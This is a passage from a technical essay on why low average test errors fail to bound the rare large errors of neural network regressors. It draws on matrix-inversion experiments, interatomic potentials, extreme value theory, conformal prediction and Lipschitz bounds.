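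Such a rule is still useful. Suppose a user gives the network only matrices with a condition number below 62 and sends the rest to ordinary software. From Charton's percentages, about 11 percent of the matrices would go to the software, and the network would fail on about 1.3 percent of the others, compared with 11 percent of all matrices without the rule. That is a large improvement from one quick test, but it is still far from a guarantee.

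For eigenvectors, the warning comes from the output instead of the input. The matrix of predicted eigenvectors should be orthogonal, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are at right angles, and an orthogonal matrix has a condition number of 1. In the 2022 tests, the predicted matrix's condition number was below 1.045 for 99.94 percent of the correct predictions and above it for 96.7 percent of the failures. Charton points out that these rules are unnecessary in linear algebra, where a few matrix multiplications check the answer. They would be more useful for a regressor whose answers are hard to check.

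Charton also concludes, more reassuringly, that when the models get an answer wrong, they produce "rough approximations" of the right answer rather than absurd output. All 10,000 predicted inverses in the 2021 test were well-formed matrices, and the score rose from 89.6 percent at a 5 percent tolerance to 96.6 percent at 25 percent. So about two thirds of the failures at 5 percent were off by between 5 and 25 percent.

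The other third, 3.4 percent of all outputs, missed even at a 25 percent tolerance. The results are better when the predictions are compared with the true inverse, with 99.5 percent of them within 25 percent in the 2021 test and 99.6 percent in the 2022 test. But about 50 matrices in the earlier test and 200 in the later one still had larger errors. Charton doesn't give the sizes of these errors, so his evidence supports a claim about most failures but not about the worst ones.

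Whether an answer is roughly right also depends on how it is used. By Charton's count, 84 percent of the failures in the 2022 test were within 5 percent of the true inverse. Using one of these predicted inverses to solve a system of equations could still give a badly wrong solution, as in the 2×2 example in the previous section.

### When the inputs change

An accuracy score falls when more of the inputs come from the region where the network fails, as in the example of the network with a spike. Knowing where that region lies therefore makes it easier to predict the score on new inputs.

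The share of difficult inputs can vary widely between distributions of random matrices. For 5×5 symmetric matrices with eigenvalues from the semicircle distribution, Charton reports a median condition number of 9.4, with a tenth of the matrices above 52. For matrices with eigenvalues from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes covariance matrices of random data, the median is 190. A network that starts to fail at condition numbers around 50 or 60 would therefore have trouble with roughly a tenth of the first kind and more than half of the second.

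Charton's results for inverting symmetric matrices fit this expectation. A model trained on semicircle matrices scored 81 percent on new semicircle matrices, but none of his seven models scored above 17 percent on Marchenko–Pastur matrices. Even the one trained on them scored only 16 percent. In 2021 he had suggested adding more matrices with large condition numbers to the training data. The later experiment gives that idea little support, because the model trained on the set with the smallest condition numbers generalised about as well as those trained on sets with larger ones.

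Computing eigenvalues does not involve this kind of magnification, but a change of inputs can be just as damaging. In the 2021 paper, Charton trained a model on symmetric matrices with independent entries between −10 and 10, and scored it at a 2 percent tolerance. He then varied the standard deviation of the entries. The score stayed at 96 percent or more for standard deviations between 0.6 and 1 times the original, but fell to 26 percent at 1.1 times and 2 percent at 1.3 times.

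These matrices are no harder than the original ones. Doubling every entry of a matrix doubles its eigenvalues, so a user who knew about the problem could scale a matrix down before giving it to the network and scale the answer back up. No similar fix is available for matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive. The model scored 0 percent on those, even when their eigenvalues had the usual spread.

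Training on broader data fixed this, but the result depended on how Charton broadened the data. The table gives the accuracy at a 2 percent tolerance for some of his training sets.

| Training matrices | Independent entries, original spread | Independent entries, 1.2 times the spread | Positive eigenvalues | Laplace eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent entries, one spread | 100 | 7 | 0 | 26 |
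| Independent entries, many spreads | 98 | 97 | 0 | 53 |
| Independent entries and positive eigenvalues | 99 | 14 | 99 | 20 |
| Independent entries and Laplace eigenvalues | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Laplace eigenvalues only | 99 | 99 | 100 | 96 |

Training on many spreads solved the problem of scale but did not help with positive matrices. Adding positive matrices solved that problem but lowered most of the other scores. Adding matrices with Laplace-distributed eigenvalues solved both problems, even though few of those matrices have only positive eigenvalues. Charton could not have seen these differences from the score on the original test set, which was between 98 and 100 percent for every model in the table.

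The repair also has limits. In the 2022 paper, a model trained on 10×10 Laplace matrices scored 100 percent on six distributions but 74 percent on the seventh, Marchenko–Pastur. Success on several distributions makes success on another more likely, but each new distribution still needs to be tested.

The problem is more severe when new inputs lie outside the range of the training data. Pastore and Carnini (2021), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, trained a ReLU network with eight hidden units on the function x² between 0 and 1. Its mean squared error was about 0.000005, or a typical error of about 0.002. Between 1 and 2, outside the training data, the network's output continued as a straight line while the true function kept curving upwards. Every ReLU network eventually does this, because its slope cannot change beyond its last bend. A line tangent to the curve at x = 1 reaches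 3 at x = 2, where the correct answer is 4. That error of 1 is several hundred times the typical error on the training range.

Pastore and Carnini found the same pattern with nuclear binding energies, the energies that hold atomic nuclei together. They took the correct values from two theoretical models instead of measurements so they could check the network everywhere. They trained on nuclei that experimenters have measured and tested on heavier isotopes of calcium and lead. The root mean square error per particle was about 50 keV on the training data and 100 keV on the validation data. The predictions remained reasonable for a few isotopes beyond the training range, then mostly drifted away from the correct values. Pastore and Carnini conclude that the validation error clearly underestimates the error in this region. In one case the predictions for lead stayed accurate well outside the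 training range, which they attribute to chance.

### Potentials with low test errors that failed in simulations

Matrices and parabolas are convenient test cases because the correct answer is always available. Machine-learned interatomic potentials are a harder and more practical case. Researchers use them to simulate how atoms move in small time steps, and the interesting events may be rare.

Kang, Purcell and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, trained neural network potentials for 112 bulk materials. They sampled the training data at random from existing simulations that used quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces. On unseen test data, the mean absolute error was below 1 meV per atom in energy and below 0.01 eV per ångström in force for every material. With errors this low, all 112 potentials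 appeared reliable.

To find weaknesses, the researchers then trained six networks for each material, ran a simulation with their average prediction, and noted the configurations on which the networks disagreed most. They computed the correct forces and energies for some of these, added them to the training data and repeated the process. Ten of the 112 materials needed several rounds to converge, although their initial test errors were similar to the others'. In all ten, the original potentials made wrong predictions in regions that the training data did not cover.

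Defects can form spontaneously in copper iodide (CuI) at 300 K, but they appear only occasionally in the quantum-mechanical simulations, in one case after more than 35 picoseconds. Kang and colleagues deliberately trained a potential on a simulation without any defects, to imitate a user who doesn't know about them. They then ran thirty one-nanosecond simulations with the potential, which did not reproduce the defect state. This matters because earlier work had found that the defects reduce the material's thermal conductivity by a factor of 3.5.

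The potential for silver gallium selenide (AgGaSe₂) had the opposite fault. It predicted a stable defect that does not exist in the quantum-mechanical calculation, and one simulation fell into this false state after 480 picoseconds. More training data from the same source did not help. Adding data from the region of the false state corrected the fault but raised the mean energy error on the test data, so a comparison by average error would have favored the faulty version. The researchers still considered the higher error acceptable.

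The search found problems in ten potentials, but this doesn't prove that the other 102 are free of them. Kang and colleagues reported mean errors, not tolerance scores. A tolerance score on the same test data would probably have missed the problems too, because the relevant configurations were absent from those data or very rare.

*A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, by Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026), suggests that this experience is common in the field. A potential with a good root mean square error on a fixed test set may still produce unphysical motion or break down in a long simulation. A defect or a reactive site can dominate the physics of a system while contributing almost nothing to the overall error. Behler and colleagues therefore want developers always to report the error distribution, along with tests of the quantities the simulation is meant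 to predict. They add that a potential with a mediocre test error may still be adequate, because its errors cancel when the final result combines many predictions.

### Many calls to the same network

How much a rare error matters depends partly on how often the network runs. Suppose it fails on one input in 10,000, which means a tolerance accuracy of 99.99 percent. If a program calls it n times with independent inputs from the test distribution, the chance of at least one failure is

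1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with p = 0.0001.

If failures are independent, a network that fails on one call in 10,000 has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 calls. The chance rises to 63 percent for 10,000 calls and more than 99 percent for 50,000. A network with 99 percent accuracy is more likely than not to fail at least once in 69 calls. To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 calls below 1 percent, the failure rate has to be about one in a million.

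Call counts like these are common. Simulating a nanosecond of motion at 5 femtoseconds per step, the step length Kang and colleagues used to explore new configurations, takes 200,000 steps, and each step needs a new set of forces. Behler and colleagues mention results that combine information from millions of evaluations.

The calls in a simulation are not independent, however, because each configuration closely resembles the one before, so failures come in clusters. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 10,000 calls consist of ten blocks of 1,000 nearly identical inputs, and that the network fails on all of a block or none of it. The average number of failures per 10,000 calls is still 1, but the chance of any failure is about 0.1 percent, compared with 63 percent for independent calls. When a failure occurs, there are 1,000 in a row. Whether clustering is good or bad depends on whether the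 program can tolerate a long run of wrong answers.

The effect of a rare large error also depends on how the program uses the outputs. If it averages 10,000 quantities of similar size and one of them is too large by 1,000 percent, the average is off by only about 0.1 percent. But if it uses each output to choose its next input, a single bad output can lead it to inputs outside the test distribution, where the measured failure rate no longer applies.

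### Searching over a regressor's outputs

So far the failing inputs have turned up by chance. An optimiser, a program that searches for the input with the highest or lowest predicted value, can be far more likely to select a failing input than chance would be.

Suppose an engineer generates 10,000 candidate designs, predicts the strength of each with a regressor, and builds the one with the highest prediction. The regressor is accurate on 99.99 percent of designs and overestimates the rest by 1,000 percent, and no design is eleven times as strong as another. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one candidate is overestimated, in which case the engineer will build an overestimated design. The regressor therefore fails on one in 10,000 of all designs but on 63 percent of the designs that get built. Generating more candidates raises that percentage. If the errors were underestimates, the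 engineer would rarely notice them, because designs that look weak don't get built.

Something similar happens unintentionally in physical simulations. Atoms tend to settle into arrangements of low energy, so a potential that gives some arrangement a falsely low energy will draw the simulation towards it. Morrow and colleagues call such an arrangement a false minimum, which a simulation readily visits and can't easily leave, even if the potential is correct everywhere else. In their example, a compression simulation using a candidate potential for silicon should have ended in a crystal, but the atoms got stuck in an unphysical disordered structure. The invented defect in silver gallium selenide is another false minimum.

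Evaluating real designs is expensive, so engineers and scientists often train a network on past results and then search for the input with the best predicted value. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) warns that this search can move away from the training data to places where predictions are very uncertain. The optimiser may then exploit the network's errors instead of finding good designs, which the review calls "objective (or reward) hacking".

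A bound on the worst-case error would limit the damage. Suppose the network's output f̂ is within E of the true value f for every admissible input. Let x* be the truly best input and x̂ the one that maximises the network's output. Then

f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − E ≥ f̂(x*) − E ≥ f(x*) − 2E.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because x̂ has the highest predicted value. So x̂ is at most 2E worse than the best input. With only a mean error or a tolerance score, the first step fails, since x̂ may be the input where the network's error is largest.

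One might hope that a cleverer method could get around this by using the same data differently. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, review theorems by Balkanski and colleagues that rule this out in general. One of them concerns maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets that together contain as many elements as possible. From a moderate number of random examples, a learner can find a function f̃ that satisfies

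β f̃(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ f̃(x)

on all but a small share of inputs, where β is a number slightly below 1. With β = 0.95, the prediction is never too low and at most about 5 percent too high on those inputs, so this is very close to a tolerance score. The optimisation is also manageable for someone who can evaluate f at will, since a simple greedy method always achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage. Yet no method that sees only a moderate number of random examples can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best coverage. As the problem grows, the fraction that it can guarantee shrinks towards zero.

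A second theorem gives the same kind of result for the mean absolute error. It concerns a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. These functions are easy to learn with a low mean error, and convex functions are easy to minimise when one can evaluate them freely. From a moderate number of random examples, however, no method can guarantee to get much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, which is half the entire range. ("Moderate" here means a number that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.)

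These theorems use specially constructed families of functions. In each family, the best input depends on a hidden grouping of the variables, and random examples reveal almost everything about the function except the part of the grouping that matters. Ordinary design problems may well be easier, but the theorems rule out any general argument that a low average error or a high tolerance score implies a good optimum.

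Qian and colleagues also prove that, for several standard optimisers, it is enough for the network to be accurate at the points the optimiser visits. This is a much weaker requirement than an error bound over all admissible inputs. But those points depend on the network's own predictions, including its errors, so an engineer usually can't list them in advance and test them.

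## What a finite test sample can say about rare large errors

An engineer usually can't list in advance the inputs a network will have to handle, but can test the network on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. Such a test supports firm conclusions about how often the network fails, but much weaker ones about how large the failures can be. It supports no conclusions about the largest possible error unless the engineer also assumes something about the network and the reference function.

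### A test with no failures

Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs in D, where failing means having an error above some chosen tolerance. A tester draws n inputs independently from D. Each one passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean test would be a remarkable coincidence. By the usual convention, the tester rules out every p that would give a clean test less than 5 percent of the time. The largest remaining p satisfies

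(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for n above 30 to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. At n = 30 the exact limit is 9.5 percent and the approximation is 10 percent.

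After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.03 percent. Charton's score of 100 percent on 10,000 matrices is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a program that called the network another 10,000 times would have a 95 percent chance of at least one failure.

The 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6 for 99 percent confidence and 6.9 for 99.9 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level, because the choice of level can matter when data are scarce. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three as pessimistic and notes that the pessimism compounds when one combines several limits. For example, suppose a program uses five networks, each tested on 10,000 inputs without a failure. Adding the five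 limits gives 0.15 percent, although the networks are unlikely to all be at their limits together. Running the whole program on 10,000 fresh inputs without a failure would lower the limit to 0.03 percent.

To show that a network fails on fewer than one input in a billion, a tester needs to run about 3 billion inputs without a failure. The network is fast, so the time depends mostly on the reference function. Computing 3 billion reference answers on one processor takes 35 days at a millisecond each, or 95 years at a second each, although more processors would shorten this.

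Butler and Finelli worked through the same problem for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Life-critical systems are typically required to have a failure probability of at most one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

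Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. But a system that reads ten inputs a second would need a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take some 340,000 years. Developers who retrain a network after each failure have the same problem. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 16 days. Testing is similarly practical for a regressor that a program calls rarely and whose reference function is quick to compute.

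### A test with some failures

If 10 of 10,000 inputs fail, the natural estimate of the failure rate is 0.1 percent. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the uncertainty in this estimate without relying on a normal approximation. Its lower end is the failure rate at which 10 or more failures would occur with a probability of 2.5 percent, and its upper end is the rate at which 10 or fewer would. Here the interval runs from 0.048 to 0.184 percent. The upper end is almost four times the lower, so this test is too small to reliably rank two networks that score 99.9 and 99.85 percent.

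If only the upper limit matters, the whole 5 percent can go on that side, as it does in the rule of three.

| Failures in 10,000 tests | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.063% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.105% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.170% |

A single failure raises the limit by about half, which is often tolerable. If the developers retrain the network on the failing input, they need a fresh sample to test it. The calculation no longer applies to the original 10,000 inputs, even if the new network passes on all of them, because the developers used those inputs to choose it.

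### How many tests the spike requires

The network with the narrow triangular bump on [0,1] fails a 5 percent tolerance on a share 0.00000935 of its inputs. The probability that 10,000 uniform random tests all miss those inputs is

(1 − 0.00000935)^10,000 ≈ 0.91.

The tester needs about 3/0.00000935, or 320,000, tests for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If a test of 10,000 inputs finds none, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.03 percent. That bound is correct, since the true rate is about thirty times lower, but the network is still off by 1 at the tip of the bump.

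A hit would also be a poor guide to the bump's height, because the error at a random point on the base is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Errors above 0.9 occur only on the middle tenth of the base. The tester needs about 3 million tests for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

An evenly spaced grid can miss the bump too. A grid with a spacing of 0.00001 has points at 0.3 and 0.30001, where the bump starts and ends, so the error is zero at all 100,001 points. The confidence limits above apply only to random draws.

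Knowing roughly where large errors occur helps far more than running extra tests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which is about forecasting the failures of AI agents, describes importance sampling. In this method, a tester samples more heavily from inputs likely to cause failures, then reweights the results to match the original distribution. If a tester suspected the interval from 0.3 to 0.301 and sampled only there, 0.935 percent of inputs would fail, and about 320 tests would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Since the interval holds a thousandth of all inputs, the tester would divide the observed failure rate by 1,000 to get its contribution to the overall rate. The paper warns that this method deliberately causes many failures, which may be dangerous with an agent. With a regressor, it is harmless as long as nobody acts on the test outputs.

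### How likely a new record is

Counting failures requires a tolerance. A tester without one can instead ask how likely the next error is to exceed every error so far.

Take N test inputs and one new input, all independent draws from D, and suppose that no two errors are exactly equal. Nothing distinguishes the new input from the others, so each of the N + 1 errors is equally likely to be the largest. The new one is therefore the largest with probability 1/(N + 1). Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, use this result to argue that reporting the maximum test error is not enough. (If ties are possible, the probability of strictly exceeding the old maximum is at most 1/(N + 1).)

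By the same argument, if a program makes m further calls, the largest of all N + m errors is among the new ones with probability m/(N + m). After a test of 10,000 inputs, another 10,000 calls have a 50 percent chance of producing an error larger than any in the test. After a test of 100,000 inputs, a million further calls have a 91 percent chance. The largest error seen in testing is therefore a poor guide to the largest error in long use.

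These probabilities are averages over all the test samples a tester might have drawn, and an unlucky sample can have an unusually low maximum. The rule of three accounts for this by bounding the share of inputs whose error exceeds the observed maximum at about 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. Neither calculation depends on the size of the new record error, which may be slightly larger than the old one or a thousand times as large.

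### Markov's inequality

Markov's inequality limits the frequency of large errors using only an average. Inputs with an error above x make up a share P(e > x) of all inputs, and each of them contributes at least xᵐ to the mean of eᵐ, for any positive power m. The other inputs contribute zero or more. Hence

P(e > x) ≤ (mean of eᵐ) / xᵐ.

Junike and Oesting apply this to an earlier network that prices financial contracts, for which the published mean squared error is 1.65 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing that by 0.0033² shows that the pricing error exceeds 0.0033 dollars, a third of a US cent, for at most 0.15 percent of contracts. Using the mean absolute error instead gives a limit of 2.9 percent. Junike and Oesting consider even 0.15 percent too high, because firms typically trade millions of such contracts. At that rate, a million trades could include 1,500 contracts with errors above the threshold.

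The inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, so the limit is usually loose. It also requires the true mean of e², but a tester has only a sample mean. For the network with the spike, the true mean is about 0.0000033, which limits the share of errors above 0.5 to 0.0000133. The actual share is 0.000005. But if a sample misses the spike, every error in it is zero, and putting the sample mean into the formula gives a limit of zero on the share of errors above any positive threshold.

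### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods, crashes and other rare large events, tries to get more from the same sample by modelling the tail. It relies on a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. Under mild conditions, the amounts by which errors exceed a high threshold u approximately follow one family of distributions, the generalized Pareto family, whatever the rest of the error distribution looks like:

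P(e > x | e > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

The scale σ sets how far errors typically exceed the threshold u, and the shape γ sets how quickly the tail dies out. If γ is positive, the distribution has no upper limit and very large errors remain fairly common. If γ is negative, errors can't exceed x* = u − σ/γ. A continuous error on a closed and bounded set of inputs has a maximum, so Junike and Oesting argue that γ can't be positive for an ordinary network and reference function, but standard estimation methods often give a positive value.

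Their own procedure works as follows.

1. Sort the N errors and choose k, for example 1 percent of N. The threshold u is the error with exactly k errors above it.
2. Estimate x*. Their formula starts from the observed maximum and adds the difference between u and a weighted average of the k errors from u downwards.
3. Estimate γ as the average of ln(1 − (e − u)/(x* − u)) over the k errors above u, which is always negative.
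4. Calculate P(e > x) ≈ (k/N) × (1 − (x − u)/(x* − u))^(−1/γ) for any x between u and x*.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test inputs have errors above 2 percent, and that the estimates are x* = 6 percent and γ = −0.5. The chance of an error above 5 percent is then 0.01 × (1 − 3/4)² ≈ 0.06 percent. If x* is really 7 percent and γ is unchanged, the chance is 0.16 percent. An error above 6.5 percent, which would be impossible if x* were 6 percent, would then occur on average once in 10,000 inputs. Uncertainty about x* matters more for larger errors.

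#### The test on option prices

Junike and Oesting tested the procedure on a network that prices American put options, contracts that let the holder sell a stock at a fixed price at any time up to a set date. The network had five inputs and three hidden layers of 300 units, and they computed the correct prices with a slow numerical method. They drew 100 test sets of 100,000 contracts each. They could then estimate the tail from one set and compare the estimate with the frequencies in all 10 million contracts, which they treated as the truth.

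Using a single test set, they estimated a 0.26 percent chance (plus or minus 0.03) of an error above 0.33 US cents, close to the true 0.25 percent. Simply counting the errors above 0.33 cents would have been about as accurate, because each test set contains around 250 of them and the standard deviation of such a count is about 16, or 0.016 percentage points.

Larger errors test the theory better. The estimates stayed precise up to the error that only 0.01 percent of contracts exceed, and beyond that they became unreliable. A test set of 100,000 contains about ten errors above that level. So the method needed at least a handful of observations in the region of interest to work well. With those, it gives a smooth curve and an estimate of the average excess (0.03 cents above the threshold). Junike and Oesting attribute the unreliability further out to uncertainty about x*, the number on which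 a worst-case claim depends. Markov's inequality greatly overestimated the probabilities throughout, though less so with the fourth power of the error than with the square.

#### Modelling the largest error in each sample

Michelucci and Venturini (2025), in *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains*, propose extreme value theory as a general tool for estimating worst-case prediction failures. In their main method, they repeatedly split a dataset into training and validation parts, train a new model each time, and record its largest validation error. They then fit a generalized extreme value distribution, the counterpart for maxima of the generalized Pareto family, to these errors. Their main results use linear regression, and none of the six other model types they compare is a neural network.

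The largest errors are much bigger than the average error in all the paper's examples. For predicting a disease progression score from the records of 442 diabetes patients, the mean absolute error was 44.9, and the largest error was estimated to stay below 177.2 in 95 percent of validation sets. For predicting national life expectancy from World Health Organization data, the mean error was 2.8 years, and the corresponding estimate for the largest error was 25.6 years.

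Some of the reported percentiles can't be right. The 95th percentile of the largest life expectancy error is given as 25.6 years, but the fitted parameters imply a 95th percentile of 21.3 and a maximum of about 23.5. In a synthetic example, Michelucci and Venturini give a 95th percentile of 27.4 for the largest absolute error and 465.7 for the largest squared error. The second should be the square of the first, but the square root of 465.7 is 21.6. The corrected life expectancy figure of 21.3 years is still more than seven times the mean of 2.8.

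A more basic problem is that every split reuses the same data. However many times the 442 patients are divided, the largest errors come from the same few people, and no split can include a kind of patient missing from the records. Because each split also trains a new model, the result describes the training method more than any particular trained network. Michelucci and Venturini list other limitations, including the assumption that the error distribution stays constant over time and unreliable estimates for small datasets.

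#### Large errors with a separate cause

The theorem holds in the limit as the threshold approaches the largest possible error, and a tester can't tell from the sample how close the threshold is. Suppose the network with the spike has small errors everywhere else, spread evenly between 0 and 0.01. About nine in ten samples of 10,000 contain only these small errors. They follow a generalized Pareto distribution with γ = −1 exactly, and the estimated largest error is close to 0.01, about a hundredth of the true one. The theorem still holds, because the errors above 0.01 also follow a generalized Pareto distribution, but these samples contain none of them.

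Extreme value theory is therefore more trustworthy when the largest errors have the same cause as the moderately large ones. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of the field, says that extrapolations are inherently difficult to evaluate and that some methods still lack theoretical guarantees. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* trains the model so that forecasts of its worst performance become accurate. It notes that lowering every score by the same factor does not change the shape of the tail. By the same reasoning, halving all of a regressor's errors makes it more accurate but does not make its worst error easier to forecast.

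### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses errors on data held out from training to build an interval around each new prediction. To cover the correct answer with probability 1 − α, the user sorts the n held-out errors and takes the one with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

For example, suppose a network predicts temperatures, and nine held-out predictions are off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 4.0 degrees. For 80 percent coverage the rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth error is 0.9. If the network predicts 20 degrees for a new input, the interval runs from 19.1 to 20.9. As in the 1/(N + 1) result, a new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the other nine, so it is no larger than the eighth of those nine with probability 8/10.

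The 80 percent interval would be the same if the largest error were 400 degrees instead of 4. For 90 percent coverage, the rank is 9 and the interval is the prediction plus or minus 4.0. For 95 percent, the rank rounds up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method returns an infinite interval, which is certain to contain the true value but puts no limit on the error.

*Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks* (Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb, 2019) adapted the method to neural networks. The network outputs a lower limit, a middle value and an upper limit, and the held-out data determine a single factor that stretches or shrinks all the intervals. Inputs that the network treats as harder get wider intervals, while the coverage guarantee stays the same.

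The guarantee is an average in two respects. First, it averages over the held-out samples the user might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows how coverage can vary from one sample to another. If the errors have no ties and (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, the standard deviation of the coverage is √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). In the temperature example that is 12 percentage points, so the actual coverage could easily be 65 percent. With 1,000 held-out errors and a target of 90 percent, it is about 1 point. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects this to tolerance limits, a much older method by the statistician Wilks. Using the largest held-out error as the half-width of the interval gives the rule of three again.

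Collecting more data reduces that variation, but the guarantee also averages over inputs, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, and no amount of data changes this. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) points out that whole regions of inputs, such as a subgroup of patients, may get inaccurate predictions even when the overall coverage is as promised. The spike is an extreme case. If no held-out input falls on it, every held-out error is zero, so the intervals have zero width. These intervals contain the correct answer on 99.999 percent of inputs but almost nowhere on the base of the spike.

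Ideally, a guarantee would hold at each input separately. For a regressor with a definite correct answer, that would amount to a worst-case bound, because a finished interval at a given input either contains the answer or doesn't. Several researchers have proved that no useful method can provide such a guarantee for every possible data distribution. When inputs vary continuously, the method's intervals would need infinite expected length, because some distribution always agrees with the sample but behaves quite differently in a small region between the sampled points. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that similar difficulties remain even for some weaker goals.

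#### Intervals beyond the largest held-out error

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) combines conformal prediction with extreme value theory to avoid infinite intervals at high confidence levels. The method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest held-out errors and uses it to estimate an error bound beyond the observed range. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 held-out errors, the plain estimate often gave too little coverage when the sample was small. Using the upper end of a confidence interval instead mostly solved this. However, the most cautious version gave no finite interval in up to 85 percent of runs with 1,000 errors, and its coverage was still slightly too low in one scenario with a target miss rate of one in 100,000.

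They also forecast the flow of the river Aare at Bern one day ahead, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 years for testing. At a confidence level of 99.99 percent, standard conformal intervals were infinite, while theirs were finite and met the target. But the test is too short to establish so high a level. At the target rate, 38 years would contain only 1.4 misses on average, and none about a quarter of the time. Even with no misses in those 13,880 days, the rule of three would only bound the miss rate below 0.022 percent, more than twice the target.

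### What all these methods assume

All these calculations assume that the test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use. (Conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker assumption, that the order of the data carries no information.) The assumption is easy to satisfy with random matrices but hard with river data. Pasche and colleagues, for example, left out all data after 1999 because the distribution had shifted substantially.

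A known limit on the shift in inputs also limits the failure rate in use. If no region of inputs is more than c times as probable in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing. With c = 2, a limit of 0.03 percent on the failure rate in testing becomes 0.06 percent in use. But if all inputs in use come from the base of the spike, c is 100,000, and the corrected limit is useless because it is above 100 percent.

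Dependence between inputs reduces the effective size of the test. If 10,000 test inputs fall into ten blocks that each pass or fail as a whole, as in the earlier simulation example, 10,000 passes provide only as much evidence as ten independent passes. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26 percent, instead of 0.03 percent.

### Why sampling alone can't bound the worst case

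Even a perfect finite test sample cannot by itself bound a network's worst-case error. Adding a spike to the network's output that lies entirely between the test inputs leaves every test result unchanged, so any method that uses only those results must give the same bound with or without the spike. Because the spike can have any height, no finite bound can be valid for all such networks. Pasche and colleagues similarly conclude that strict guarantees for extrapolated quantiles are impossible from a finite sample without additional assumptions.

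One assumption that would be enough is a limit on how steep the error can be. Suppose the error changes by at most L per unit of change in the input (L is a Lipschitz constant of the error), and every admissible input lies within a distance d of some tested input. Then

worst-case error ≤ observed maximum + L × d.

For the network with the spike, L is 200,000. If a tester divides [0,1] into 10,000 equal cells and tests the centre of each, d is 0.00005 and the second term is 10. The bound is valid, but the true worst-case error is only 1. Reducing the second term to 0.05 takes 2 million cells. The number of grid points grows very quickly with the number of inputs, and a grid with 100 points along each of five inputs has 10 billion points.

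The tester also has to know L. They can't determine it from the slopes between tested points, because the steepest slope may lie between two of those points, just as the largest error may. Finding a valid L requires analyzing the network's weights and the reference function.

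## Searching for the largest error and training against it

A tester who can run both the network f̂ and the reference function f can use an optimiser to search for bad inputs instead of relying on random sampling. The optimiser maximises the error e(x) = |f̂(x) − f(x)| over the admissible inputs X. The largest error it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case error, but finding only small errors does not by itself prove that the worst-case error is small.

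### How to search

If the derivatives of f are available, the simplest method is gradient ascent. The tester picks a random admissible input, computes the gradient of the error, takes a small step in the direction that increases the error fastest, and repeats until the error stops rising. If a step leaves X, the tester moves back to the nearest admissible input. The search leads to a local maximum, which may not be the largest error in X, so the tester repeats it from many starting points.

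For the network with the spike, about 300,000 random starts give a 95 percent chance that at least one falls on the base of the bump. Gradient ascent from that start reaches the tip, where the error is 1, as long as the steps are small enough not to jump over it. Starts outside the bump can't move toward it, because the error there is zero and so is the gradient. Random testing needs about 3 million inputs to find an error above 0.9. Gradient ascent works much better when large errors have broad slopes around them.

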